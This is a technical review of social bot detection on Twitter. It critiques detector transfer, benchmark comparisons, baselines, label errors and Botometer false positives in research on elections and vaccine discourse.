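The detectors in these tests learned from labels, and most judged one account at a time. Cresci and colleagues offer unsupervised detectors as a counterexample. These might find a new botnet if its members are synchronised, whatever they post about.

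There is little evidence on whether detectors that look for similar behaviour across accounts work on new data. *TwiBot-22* tests a rebuilt version of one such method, which writes each account's actions as a string of letters and labels accounts as bots if their strings share a long stretch. Its accuracy was 37% on Cresci-2015, 34% on Cresci-2017 and 48% on TwiBot-20, all below the score from always guessing the more common class. On Cresci-2015, it found almost no bots (its F1 was 0.01) and was no more accurate than calling every account human. That may be because many of the fake followers in that dataset have few posts to compare. On TwiBot-20, the crawl may have picked up only a few members of each botnet. But Cresci-2017 contains large groups of spam bots, so the low score there could also mean that the rebuilt version or its settings differed from the original.

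One of Echeverría and colleagues' classes came from DeBot, which detects accounts that tweet in sync. Botometer gave only 8% of these accounts a score above 0.5. The two tools look for different things, but without ground truth nobody can tell which classified the accounts correctly. A better test would fix a group-based detector's settings using one botnet, then hide another botnet among ordinary accounts and count how many accounts of each kind the detector flags.

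### Testing on later bots

*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* introduced MGDIL, a detector designed to transfer. Its authors trained it on 13 older datasets and tested it on TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23, the botnet that gave itself away with ChatGPT's refusal messages. MGDIL turns each profile into a standard text, and a language model summarises the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. A smaller language model then learns from these texts by minimising

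total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × dataset loss + λ₂ × contrast loss

The classification loss penalises misclassifications. The dataset loss trains a second network to predict which dataset an account came from, and trains the main model to make that prediction harder. This targets the weakness Hays and colleagues found. The contrast loss pulls accounts with the same label from different datasets closer together in the model's internal representation. The two λs set the weights of the dataset and contrast losses.

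MGDIL's accuracy was 79.8% on TwiBot-20 and 96.4% on Fox8-23. On Fox8-23, its macro-F1 was 0.94, compared with 0.23 to 0.36 for four older methods that used only profile data. The contribution of the two added losses is less clear, because the paper gives the macro-F1 for versions trained without them as 0.70 in one table and 0.89 in another.

Neither test measures transfer cleanly. On TwiBot-20, MGDIL was less accurate than the rule that checks only the verified badge, which is 82% accurate. MGDIL may have learned part of that rule, because its training data included Celebrity-2019 and Verified-2019, two collections of verified people. A transfer test can't detect a shortcut that works on both the training and test datasets.

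Fox8-23 took its human accounts from four older datasets, three of which were also in MGDIL's training data. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 suggests that only about a fifth of the test accounts were human, possibly because the researchers removed the duplicates. With that mix, calling every account a bot would be about 80% accurate.

The researchers also gave MGDIL's representations of accounts to the five graph networks that had transferred poorly from Cresci-2015. All five then scored between 79.1% and 79.6% on TwiBot-20, about the same as MGDIL scored without any follow links, so the improvement came from the representations. This is some evidence against the idea that transfer depends mainly on the follow network, though TwiBot-20's network is very sparse.

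Kong and colleagues added tweets from their simulated bots to the training data. Their detector then transferred better between communities and to datasets it was not trained on.

### The 2026 tests on simulated bots

Bu and colleagues report training detectors on TwiBot-22 and testing them on four simulated networks. BotRGCN was 81.6% accurate on TwiBot-22, 82.7% on OASIS (a simulation with 1,000 bots), 89.9% on BotSim-24, 88.5% on EvoBot and 72.4% on GraphMind. At face value, the detector was more accurate on three of the four simulated networks than on TwiBot-22.

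Differences in the mix of accounts explain part of this. Calling every account human is 86% accurate on TwiBot-22, so BotRGCN scored below the baseline there, while OASIS and GraphMind are half bots and have a baseline of 50%. EvoBot is not really new to a detector trained on TwiBot-22, because it contains TwiBot-22 accounts with rewritten tweets. The BotSim-24 score is identical to the one Qiao and colleagues reported, so it probably isn't a transfer result. On the other two datasets, OASIS and GraphMind, BotRGCN beat the baseline by 33 and 22 points. If those figures are right, some of what it learned from TwiBot-22 transfers to simulated bots.

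La Gatta found that detectors trained on older benchmarks transferred much worse. The test accounts came from a five-day experiment on a private social network. The bots in it were trained by reinforcement learning to promote opinions on four topics, such as a wealth tax, and adapted to avoid detection. BotBuster combines separate models for posts, profile data and posting patterns, while RFS is a random forest that uses profile and activity features. Balanced accuracy in the table is calculated from the published scores.

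| Detector | Trained on | F1 on that benchmark | F1 on adaptive bots | Balanced accuracy on adaptive bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | TwiBot-20 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 56% |
| BotBuster | Cresci-2017 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 52% |
| BotBuster | Caverlee-2011 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 43% |
| RFS | TwiBot-20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 47% |
| RFS | Cresci-2017 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 38% |
| RFS | Caverlee-2011 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 50% |

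A detector that labelled every account a bot had the highest F1, 0.68. Four of the six detectors had a balanced accuracy of 50% or less. When trained and tested on the same benchmark, BotBuster scored highest on Cresci-2017 and lowest on TwiBot-20, but training on TwiBot-20 gave it its best results on other data.

The low scores have several possible causes. The bots had trained against RFS, so its failures partly reflect deliberate evasion. They had not trained against BotBuster, so its results are better evidence of poor transfer. But both detectors were also tested on an unfamiliar platform, where the human users were paid participants who had been there for only a few days.

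Retraining on accounts from the experiment raised RFS's F1 to 0.72 but BotBuster's only to 0.61, which is still below the F1 for labelling every account a bot. These results come from five-fold cross-validation within the experiment, so each retrained detector was trained on other bots from the same four campaigns it was tested on.

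## Judging a claimed improvement

A paper that introduces a new detector nearly always has a table in which that detector gets the highest score. Cresci and colleagues warn that there are now so many detectors and datasets that developers can choose comparisons that make their own work look good. *TwiBot-22* compares 35 detectors on nine datasets, which gives an idea of how many options developers have.

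### The winner changes with the benchmark

The table lists the detectors with the best average over five runs. Surnames stand for detectors that have no name of their own.

| Dataset | Highest accuracy | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | LOBO, 98.4% | LOBO, 0.988 |
| Gilani-2017 | SGBot, 78.6% | Botometer, 0.774 |
| Cresci-2017 | Lee, 98.8% | Lee, 0.993 |
| Midterm-2018 | BotHunter, 99.3% | BotHunter, 0.996 |
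| Stock-2018 | Knauth, 88.7% | Knauth, 0.940 |
| RTbust-2019 | Lee, 83.5% | Abreu, 0.835 |
| Feedback-2019 | Abreu and Miller, 77.4% | Abreu, 0.538 |
| TwiBot-20 | HGT, 86.9% | HGT and SimpleHGN, 0.882 |
| TwiBot-22 | BotRGCN, 79.7% | Kantepe, 0.587 |

Nine detectors come first or tie for first in accuracy on at least one dataset. BotHunter's developers could have claimed the best result in the field by testing only on Midterm-2018, but on TwiBot-22 BotHunter is 72.8% accurate and ranks 16th of the 29 detectors that could handle a dataset of that size.

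Two of the graph networks rank differently on the two TwiBot datasets. RGT beats BotRGCN on TwiBot-20, by 86.6% to 85.8%, but loses to it on TwiBot-22, by 76.5% to 79.7%. The first result is much weaker evidence than the second. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports that TwiBot-20's test set has 1,183 accounts, so RGT's lead is about nine accounts. If the two detectors were equally good and disagreed about 100 accounts, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a lead of about √100 = 10 accounts would be unremarkable. Averaging over five runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test accounts. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN's lead is about 3,200 accounts on a test set of a tenth of the dataset, or 100,000 accounts. That is far too large a lead to be chance, although a model related to BotRGCN helped to produce the labels.

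The ranking of detectors also depends on the score used. A detector by Kantepe and Ganiz, which uses profiles and tweets but no follow network, has the highest F1 on TwiBot-22. It scores 0.587 to BotRGCN's 0.575, but its accuracy is 3.3 points lower. The difference in F1 is smaller than either detector's standard deviation over five runs. The F1 figure may also be wrong, because the same detector's scores on Cresci-2015 are inconsistent. Its accuracy there is 97.5% and its F1 is 0.782, but 63% of the accounts are bots, so a detector with that accuracy must have an F1 of at least 0.98, even if all its errors are missed bots.

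Two of the other wins mean very little. On Feedback-2019, Miller's detector ties for first in accuracy but has an F1 of zero, so it found no bots. The test set has about 52 accounts, so classifying one account differently changes the accuracy by almost two points. On Stock-2018, Knauth's detector has a reported accuracy of 88.7% and an F1 of 0.94, but 53% of the accounts are bots, and at that accuracy the F1 can't be above about 0.90. A detector would get an F1 of 0.94 by calling every account a bot on a test set with 89% bots.

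### What the follow network is worth

*TwiBot-22* concludes that graph-based detectors are generally the best. That holds for accuracy on the two TwiBot datasets, but on Cresci-2015, which also has follow links, four detectors that don't use the network are more accurate than the best graph network.

A more direct test is to take the network away from a detector and see how much worse it gets. *TwiBot-22* does this for six detectors, including its two graph networks designed for finding bots:

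| Detector | Dataset | Accuracy with network | Accuracy without | F1 with network | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | TwiBot-20 | 85.7% | 82.6% | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| RGT | TwiBot-20 | 86.6% | 82.6% | 0.880 | 0.838 |
| BotRGCN | TwiBot-22 | 79.7% | 75.4% | 0.575 | 0.412 |
| RGT | TwiBot-22 | 76.5% | 75.4% | 0.429 | 0.412 |

Without the network of accounts, BotRGCN and RGT become the same small neural network with the same account information, so their scores are identical. On TwiBot-20, removing the network lowers accuracy by three or four points to 82.6%, about the same as a rule that checks only the verified badge. On TwiBot-22, the network adds 4.3 points to BotRGCN but only 1.1 to RGT, so its value depends heavily on how a detector uses it. Some of BotRGCN's gain there may come from matching the output of the graph neural networks that helped label the dataset.

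The results for the other four detectors are mixed. *TwiBot-22* states that all six got worse without their graphs, but a graph network by Alhosseini and colleagues became 1.9 points more accurate on TwiBot-20. Removing the graph from Knauth's detector meant deleting the follower and following counts, which appear on any profile. Its F1 on TwiBot-22 fell from 0.371 to 0.113, but that drop doesn't measure the value of knowing who follows whom.

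### Finding the baseline in the published scores

Five of the 14 detectors that could run on Midterm-2018 score within about a percentage point of the 84% majority-class baseline.

Results on TwiBot-22 are harder to interpret because the baseline, the accuracy of calling every account human, is uncertain. It may be nearer 71% on the test set, even though 86% of the dataset's accounts are labelled human. NameBot, which looks only at account names, scores 70.6% with an F1 of 0.005, and a detector that finds almost no bots should score close to the baseline unless it also labels many humans as bots. If the baseline were 86%, all 29 detectors would fall below it.

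The published scores are enough to check this. Let *x* be the share of accounts that a detector gets wrong and *t* the share that are bots it correctly catches. Then

F1 = 2t / (2t + x), so t = F1 × x / (2 × (1 − F1))

The share of bots in the test set is at least *t*, because the detector caught that many. It is at most *t* + *x*, which is the share if every error was a missed bot.

- Miller's detector has 30.4% accuracy and an F1 of 0.453, which gives t = 0.288. At least 28.8% of the test accounts are bots.
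- NameBot's scores give t = 0.001 and x = 0.294. At most 29.5% of the test accounts are bots.

The test set therefore seems to have about 29% bots, twice the share in the whole dataset. *TwiBot-22* describes a random division into training, validation and test accounts, which would have put very close to 14% bots in each part. Either the creators divided the accounts differently or the scores come from a different set of accounts. Counting the labels in the dataset's test file would settle the question.

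Against a baseline of about 71%, BotRGCN is nine points better than calling every account human, rather than six points worse. The same baseline probably applies to the 81.6% that Bu and colleagues reported for BotRGCN on TwiBot-22, if they used the official test set. However, 13 of the 29 detectors score below 71% or barely a point above it.

The two baselines also change the meaning of the drop in scores between the datasets. *TwiBot-22* reports that detectors score 2.7% lower on average than on TwiBot-20 and suggests that bots have become better at hiding. The baseline on TwiBot-20 is only 56%, so BotRGCN's margin over the baseline shrinks from 30 points on TwiBot-20 to nine on TwiBot-22. This is a much larger change than 2.7%, and noisier labels could explain it just as well as bots that hide better.

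### The same method, run twice

Developers often compare a new detector with their own rebuilt versions of older ones. Feng and colleagues rebuilt eight detectors for their 2021 paper on TwiBot-20, and much the same group rebuilt them for *TwiBot-22* a year later. The accuracies were:

| Detector | TwiBot-20, 2021 paper | TwiBot-20, 2022 paper | Cresci-2017, 2021 paper | Cresci-2017, 2022 paper |
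|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Nguyen | 71.3% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 89.3% |
| Cresci (action strings) | 47.9% | 47.8% | 40.3% | 33.5% |
| SGBot | 81.9% | 81.6% | 98.5% | 92.1% |
| Botometer | 55.8% | 53.1% | 96.0% | 94.2% |
| Lee | 74.6% | 77.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Alhosseini | 68.1% | 59.9% | No network | No network |
| Miller | 48.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 77.1% |
| Kudugunta and Ferrara | 81.7% | 59.6% | 98.0% | 88.3% |

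On TwiBot-20, three detectors scored almost the same both times, but the median difference was 2.8 points and the largest was 22. Many papers claim a best result based on a much smaller gain.

The 22-point difference probably arose because the two papers tested different versions of Kudugunta and Ferrara's detector. The 2021 version used tweets as well as profiles, while the 2022 paper lists the detector as using profile features only. The original work proposed one method for judging accounts and another for judging single tweets, so two teams could rebuild the detector differently. Published scores also differ on Cresci-2015, where *TwiBot-22* reports 75.3% for the detector and *RoGBot* reports 96.1%. A developer could make a new detector look better by comparing it with the lower published figure.

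Repeating a run with different random seeds doesn't reveal this problem. Over five runs on TwiBot-20, the standard deviation for Kudugunta and Ferrara's detector was 0.7 points, but that measures how stable one implementation is, not how closely it matches the original. Results for one method can differ even within a single paper. *TwiBot-22* reports that Alhosseini's detector is 47.7% accurate on TwiBot-22 in its main table and 70.7% accurate in its table on the effect of removing the graph.

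Researchers can avoid relying on weak rebuilt rivals by adding a new component to existing detectors and comparing each one with and without it. *ValueGraph* (2026) represents users by the values their posts express and adds these representations to the usual inputs of BotRGCN and two other graph networks on TwiBot-22. Any flaw in the rebuilt BotRGCN would affect its results both with and without the new representations.

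### One name, several datasets

The Cresci-2017 scores in the last table can't be compared fairly between the two papers, because the 2021 experiments used 9,813 accounts and the 2022 experiments used a different set of 14,368. SGBot's score fell by 6.4 points on Cresci-2017 but changed by only 0.3 points on TwiBot-20, so its program had probably stayed much the same. Wei and Nguyen's neural network shows the same pattern. Most of the drop for these two detectors therefore seems to come from the change in accounts.

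*RoGBot* used a third version of the dataset, with 8,386 accounts belonging to humans and newer spam bots. If this version kept all 3,474 humans, 59% of its accounts are bots, compared with 72% in the 9,813-account version and 76% in the 14,368-account version. A detector that labels every account a bot would therefore be 17 percentage points more accurate on the largest version than on the smallest.

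"TwiBot-22" is just as ambiguous. *What Does the Bot Say?* tested on 340 accounts from it, and Veit and Lones used five groups of 1,000. Neither paper gives the share of bots in its test accounts, but the formula used earlier for TwiBot-22's expert labels recovers it from accuracy, precision and recall. All three papers tested the language model RoBERTa:

| Paper | Test accounts | Share of bots | Majority-class baseline | RoBERTa's accuracy |
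|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TwiBot-22* | About 100,000 | About 29% | About 71% | 72.1% |
| *What Does the Bot Say?* | 340 | About 50% | About 50% | 63.3% |
| Veit and Lones | Five groups of 1,000 | About 50% | About 50% | 77.0% |

The lowest of RoBERTa's three accuracies is 13 points above its baseline, while the middle one is only one point above its own baseline. The versions of RoBERTa also differ, since Veit and Lones gave theirs account data written out as text, while the other two papers used tweets and profile descriptions. None of the three scores can be used as a competing detector's result in either of the other papers.

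Testing on a small subset also adds sampling error. *What Does the Bot Say?* claims that GPT-3.5, after training on 1,000 labelled accounts, beats the best earlier detector on TwiBot-22 by 9.1%, which is the relative rise in F1 from 0.726 to 0.792. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 76.9%, and that of its closest rival, Botometer, was 75.5%, a difference of about five of the 340 test accounts. The 95% margin of error on the 76.9% is 4.5 percentage points either way.

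### What label errors do to a gain

Even a perfect comparison on one fixed set of accounts measures agreement with labels that may be wrong. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels are wrong, at random, and that a detector is right about a share *a* of the accounts. The detector matches the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there are only two possible answers:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

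TwiBot-22's labels disagreed with researchers' judgments on 9.5% of a sample. If those judgments were correct and the errors were random, *e* would be 0.095:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 86.5% |
| 90% | 82.4% |
| 85% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 74.3% |

If 9.5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score 90.5%. The measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels. That factor is 0.81 here, so a real gain of five points shows up as about four. The 9.5% is an estimate from only 200 accounts. Given its margin of error, a perfect detector could score between about 86% and 95%, and a five-point gain could show up as 3.6 to 4.5 points.

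Label errors lower F1 more when bots are rare. If a dataset has 1,000 accounts, including 100 bots, and 9.5% of the labels in each class are flipped, about 90 bots keep their label and about 86 humans are labelled as bots. A perfect detector flags the 100 real bots and matches the label on about 90 of them, so its precision is 91%. Its recall is only 51%, because about 176 accounts are now labelled as bots. Its F1 is 0.66, which would look mediocre in most papers.

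Random errors shrink the gaps between detectors, but on a large enough test set they leave the order by accuracy unchanged. Errors that a detector shares with the labeller can reverse the order. If *c* is the share of accounts on which the detector and the label are both wrong, then

measured accuracy = a − e + 2c

If the detector's errors are unrelated to the labeller's, *c* is (1 − a)e and the formula is the same as before. A detector that copies every one of the labeller's labels has a = 1 − e and c = e, so it scores 100%, which is higher than the flawless detector's score.

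A detector that repeats only some of the labeller's mistakes can rank above a more accurate one. Detector A is right about 92% of accounts, and its errors are independent of the labeller's. Its measured accuracy is 84%. Detector B is right about only 88% of accounts, but it repeats half of the labeller's mistakes, so *c* is 0.0475 and its measured accuracy is 88%, four points above A's.

A detector is likely to share errors with the labeller when both use the same kind of model or evidence. This applies to human labellers too, if they and the detector both rely on signs such as a strange screen name. A score above 1 − *e* is therefore a warning sign of shared errors. No detector in the comparison comes near the 90.5% ceiling on TwiBot-22, but a detector can score well below the ceiling and still share some of the labeller's errors.

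### Three recent claims

*RoGBot*, a 2025 detector that links accounts with similar tweets and profiles, reports 99.8% accuracy on Cresci-2015, 99.1% on Cresci-2017 and 96.8% on PAN-2019. In its Cresci-2015 table, the scores for seven of the 11 other detectors match those in *TwiBot-22*, apart from rounding, so they seem to come from the version of the dataset with 5,301 accounts. *RoGBot* used 3,900. The table also leaves out the two detectors that did best on Cresci-2015 in *TwiBot-22*, LOBO and Lee's, whose F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.986 are slightly above *RoGBot*'s 0.985.

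The reported figures also conflict with each other. On a dataset that is half bots, 99.8% accuracy requires an F1 of at least 0.997. For Cresci-2017, *RoGBot* reports a recall of 95.5%. If 59% of the accounts are bots, the missed bots alone would limit accuracy to 97.4%, below the 99.1% reported in the same row. The rival detectors' scores for that dataset are averages over two other test sets, and two of the rivals have a higher F1. Without the predictions for each account, readers cannot tell which of these figures are right, so they are weak evidence that a detector is the best.

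*MSM-BD* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines profile pictures, account data and tweets, and claims the best result on TwiBot-22. It uses the official split of the accounts, which makes the comparison fairer than *RoGBot*'s. Its detector is 80.0% accurate and BotRGCN is 79.7% accurate, a difference of 0.36 points before rounding, which the paper describes as a 0.45% increase. The gain in F1 is larger, from BotRGCN's 0.575 to 0.611. The paper gives one figure for each score and doesn't report how much the scores vary over repeated runs.

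Wu and colleagues' table compares their detector with seven others, using scores from *TwiBot-22*. It omits GAT and GCN, which ranked second and third in accuracy in *TwiBot-22*. Leaving them out doesn't change which detector comes first, but the choice of profile-based detector for comparison makes the lead look larger. Wu and colleagues report a 13% gain in accuracy over the best detector that uses only profile features, which they take to be Abreu's, at 70.7%. SGBot scored 75.1% in the same table, but they list it as also using text and the network, although *TwiBot-22* classes it as profile-based. The gain over SGBot would be under 7%. The gain would be under 5% over a profile-based detector by Hayawi and colleagues, which scored 76.5% and is missing from the table.

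The source of the gain is also unclear. Wu and colleagues show that their way of combining the inputs beats simply joining them, but they don't test a version without pictures. TwiBot-22 stores only links to pictures, so researchers have to download them later. If more bots than humans had lost their accounts by then, a missing picture would be a clue to the label.

In *SAHG*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim the highest accuracy and F1 on Fox8-23, BotSim-24 and MGTAB. Their detector keeps what it learns from an account separate from what it learns from the account's neighbours until the final decision, so that a bot can't hide simply by connecting to real people. They dealt with several of the problems above by rebuilding all the rival detectors under one procedure, running each with three random starting points, reporting the spread of results and publishing their code.

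The choice of datasets weakens the claim about connections. Lu and colleagues treat Fox8-23 and BotSim-24 as having no real social connections, so they link accounts with similar features and give every graph-based detector the same artificial network. Only MGTAB tests whether the method makes good use of real connections. On the other two datasets, profile data alone can separate bots from humans almost perfectly, as TRACE-Bot's results showed.

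Lu and colleagues did not compare their detector with TRACE-Bot, for which Wang and colleagues had claimed the best results on the same two datasets a month earlier. Wang and colleagues describe Fox8-23 as having over 9,000 accounts, which is the number that Yang and Menczer's original search found, but the labelled dataset that Lu and colleagues used has 2,280. TRACE-Bot's test set was small enough that its margin of error on Fox8-23 is about one point either way. Finding out which detector is better would require running both on the same test accounts, preferably from a dataset where the profiles don't reveal which accounts are bots.

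### A checklist

The items below draw on Cresci and colleagues' recommendations and on the problems in this section.

1. Check that every detector in the table was tested on the same accounts. The dataset's name is not enough, so compare the number of accounts and the share of bots.
2. Compare each score with the majority-class baseline of the test set, and with the best simple rule if anyone has published one.
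3. Work out whether the accuracy, precision, recall and F1 can all be true for the stated share of bots.
4. Look up the strongest earlier detectors on that dataset. The paper should explain how it chose its rivals and include both strong and weak ones.
5. Find out who ran the rivals. If the scores come from rebuilt versions, compare them with the originals and with other rebuilds.
6. Convert relative percentages into points, and points into a number of test accounts. Compare the gain with the sampling error and with the spread over repeated runs.
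7. Ask how many labels are likely to be wrong, and whether the detector resembles whatever produced them.
8. Look for results on data collected and labelled in a different way, and for code that would let someone else repeat the test.

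## From a benchmark score to a claim about public debate

Most people who run a bot detector want to study something else, such as an election or a vaccine scare. They use the detector to sort accounts into bots and humans, then compare what the two groups did, so the detector's mistakes directly affect their results.

### One study from detector to conclusion

Studies of Twitter have usually used Botometer to detect bots. Researchers collect accounts by keyword or from lists of followers, score them from 0 to 1, choose a cut-off and count every account above it as a bot. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, supports this way of counting bots by citing Botometer's AUC of 0.99. AUC is the share of random bot-human pairs in which the bot scored higher, so it doesn't measure how many of the accounts above a cut-off are bots.

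The cut-offs vary widely. Pew Research Center (2018) used 0.43 and reported that "suspected bots" posted 66% of tweeted links to popular websites. *Social bots in election campaigns* (Keller and Klinger, 2019) used 0.76 and reported that bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% of the followers of seven German parties during the 2017 election campaign.

Dunn, Surian and colleagues (2020), in *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information Among Active Twitter Users*, studied vaccines:

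1. They sampled 53,188 US users and collected 21 million tweets about vaccines from 2017 to 2019.
2. They ran Botometer on the 5.1 million accounts behind those tweets and counted the 197,971 that scored above 0.5, or 3.9%, as bots.
3. They looked at whom the sampled users followed and retweeted, to estimate which of the tweets each user could have seen. The median user had 757 potential exposures.
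4. They compared bots with humans, and tweets critical of vaccines with the rest.

Dunn and colleagues concluded that only a small proportion of the vaccine-critical information reaching these users came from bots. In a statement from the University of Sydney (2020), Dunn went further, saying bots "play little to no role in shaping vaccine discourse" among US users. The study measured exposure and retweets, not influence on a debate. Its findings about bots also depend on who the 197,971 accounts were.

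### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Suppose a detector correctly labels 90% of bots and 90% of humans, and someone runs it on 10,000 accounts, of which 500 (5%) are bots. It flags 450 of the bots and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 humans. In total it flags 1,400 accounts, or 14%, but only 32% of those flagged are bots.

In general,

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

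where specificity is the share of humans that the detector clears. The same detector gives very different results as prevalence changes:

| Accounts that are bots | Accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 15% | 22% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

On a benchmark that is half bots, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of humans will flag half the accounts, which matches the true share of bots, and 90% of the accounts it flags will be bots. A researcher who expects the same results on a platform with far fewer bots will be badly wrong. If the platform had no bots, the detector would still flag about 10% of its accounts.

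### Correcting the count

The equation can be solved for prevalence. Epidemiologists have used the result, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the invented detector, this gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%, the right answer.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, stress that the error rates must be "transportable", meaning that they hold in the population under study. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of humans on a benchmark, and 5% of accounts in the new population are bots. If it correctly classifies only 86% of the humans there, it will flag 17.8% of accounts, and the formula will give 9.8% bots, almost twice the true share. If it correctly classifies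 95% of the humans, the formula gives −0.9%. A researcher can tell from a negative estimate that the rates are wrong, but 9.8% looks plausible. An error in recall matters less when bots are rare. If the detector catches only 60% of the bots but still correctly classifies 90% of the humans, the estimate falls to 3.1%.

Detectors often do much worse on datasets they were not trained on, so error rates from a benchmark are poorly suited to this formula. Even with the right population, estimating specificity from 500 known humans would leave a sampling error of about three percentage points either side of the 5%. In Edwards and colleagues' example, a survey of HIV in pregnancy, the correction lowers prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points because the test's validation data included only 32 uninfected people.

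Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that the usual way of counting bots is circular, because choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming how common bots are, so researchers who expect many bots will find many. One of Botometer's scores is calculated on the assumption that 15% of accounts are bots, a figure that came from an earlier version of Botometer. They are right about raw counts, but they also claim that a reliable estimate would require almost no overlap between the features of bots and humans. This is too strict, because a researcher can correct the raw count from a mediocre detector if its error rates in that population are known.

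### Scores that change with language and time

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on easy cases. Their 4,134 accounts included German and American politicians, bots (most of them self-declared), and the Varol-2017 accounts, some of which were in Botometer's training data. They scored every account daily for three months in 2019. They resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to imitate the mix of accounts on Twitter.

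At Keller and Klinger's cut-off of 0.76, 59% of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts all belonged to German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots.

Botometer's AUC was 0.93 for American politicians and 0.77 for German ones. Both tests used the same bots, so the gap comes entirely from the politicians' scores. Language is one possible cause. Another is inactivity, since most of the wrongly flagged politicians had hardly tweeted during the period. Gallwitz and Kreil found that the share of Congress members whom Botometer misclassified at a cut-off of 0.5 fell from 47% in April 2018 to 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that its developers had added those accounts to the training data. If so, the American result overstates how well Botometer works on accounts it was not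 trained on.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might automate their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the cut-off and found one automated account, which copied Facebook posts to Twitter.

Many accounts also changed class during the three months. At the same cut-off, 27% of the newly collected bots and 14% of the Varol-2017 bots crossed the line at least once, as did 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. A study that scores its accounts once could therefore get a different list of bots if it scored the same accounts a week later. A new version of Botometer, released in 2020, performed better overall, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that it dealt with some of their criticisms.

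These error rates show how correcting a published figure with rates from elsewhere can go wrong. The precision and recall for the full set of accounts imply that Botometer wrongly flagged about 2.4% of humans, and those for the German politicians imply about 5.6%. Correcting Keller and Klinger's 9.9% gives 42% bots among the parties' followers with the first set of rates and 98% with the second, and neither estimate is believable. At such a high cut-off, the detector catches so few bots that the formula's denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the rates cause large errors in the estimate.

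### Tools that flag different accounts

Different detectors can give very different results. Schuchard and Crooks (2021), in *Insights into elections*, ran three tools on 3.2 million accounts that had tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections. They used a strict cut-off of 0.80 for the two tools that give scores, Botometer and Bot-hunter. The third, DeBot, detects accounts that act in sync.

| Tool | Accounts flagged | Share of all accounts |
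|---|---|---|
| DeBot | 20,605 | 0.6% |
| Botometer | 121,780 | 3.8% |
| Bot-hunter | 130,553 | 4.1% |
| At least one of the three | 254,492 | 7.9% |
| All three | 8 | 0.0002% |

If the tools had flagged the same numbers of accounts at random, all three would have flagged about 32 of the same accounts. The overlap between Botometer and Bot-hunter was about three times what chance would produce, but it made up only 7% of the accounts that either tool flagged. The overlap between DeBot and Botometer was about half the level expected by chance.

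Part of the disagreement between the tools comes from the method. Schuchard and Crooks looked up accounts in DeBot's archive, so any account that DeBot had never examined counted as human. Strict cut-offs also reduce overlap, because two tools may both rate an account as suspicious while only one scores it above 0.80.

They conclude that researchers should combine several tools to catch more kinds of bot. But counting an account as a bot when any tool flags it also includes every tool's false alarms, and without ground truth nobody can tell whether the extra accounts are mostly bots or mostly false alarms. The choice of tool also changes which accounts a study would name as influential bots. The researchers ranked accounts by four measures of importance in the retweet network, and no suspected bot in the top 50 on any measure was flagged by more than one tool.

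### Flagged accounts checked by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated Keller and Klinger's study in May 2019 with the same cut-off. Botometer flagged 51.8% of the German parties' followers, five times the share in 2017. They sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and examined the posts, timing, conversations and apps of every 2,500th account. They judged that none of these 109 accounts was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to get a score near the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

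They then did the same with Dunn and colleagues' list, taking every 1,500th account. Of the 121 that still existed, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and researchers who used their real names, and at least two had merely retweeted an appeal that contained the word "vaccinations" and sought a blood donor for a sick dog. The other five used some automation, for example to post job openings, but none had tried to spread criticism of vaccines.

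Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer by the accounts of public figures, which media teams often run and which don't represent ordinary users. This criticism is fair for the tests on members of Congress, Nobel laureates and journalists, but it doesn't apply to the 230 accounts above, which came from systematic samples of accounts Botometer had flagged in realistic conditions.

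The complaint about shifting definitions is stronger. Gallwitz and Kreil published no rubric, and they counted people who post to Twitter through other apps as human, although Botometer's developers count partly automated accounts as bots. Still, most of the flagged accounts would be human even under a broader count of bots. In the first sample, Gallwitz and Kreil describe two accounts that shared posts from Facebook or Instagram and six that had tweeted from a game. Counting all eight as bots would raise the share of correct flags from zero to 7%. In the second sample, counting the 11 deleted accounts as bots along with the five automated ones would raise the share from 4% to 12%.

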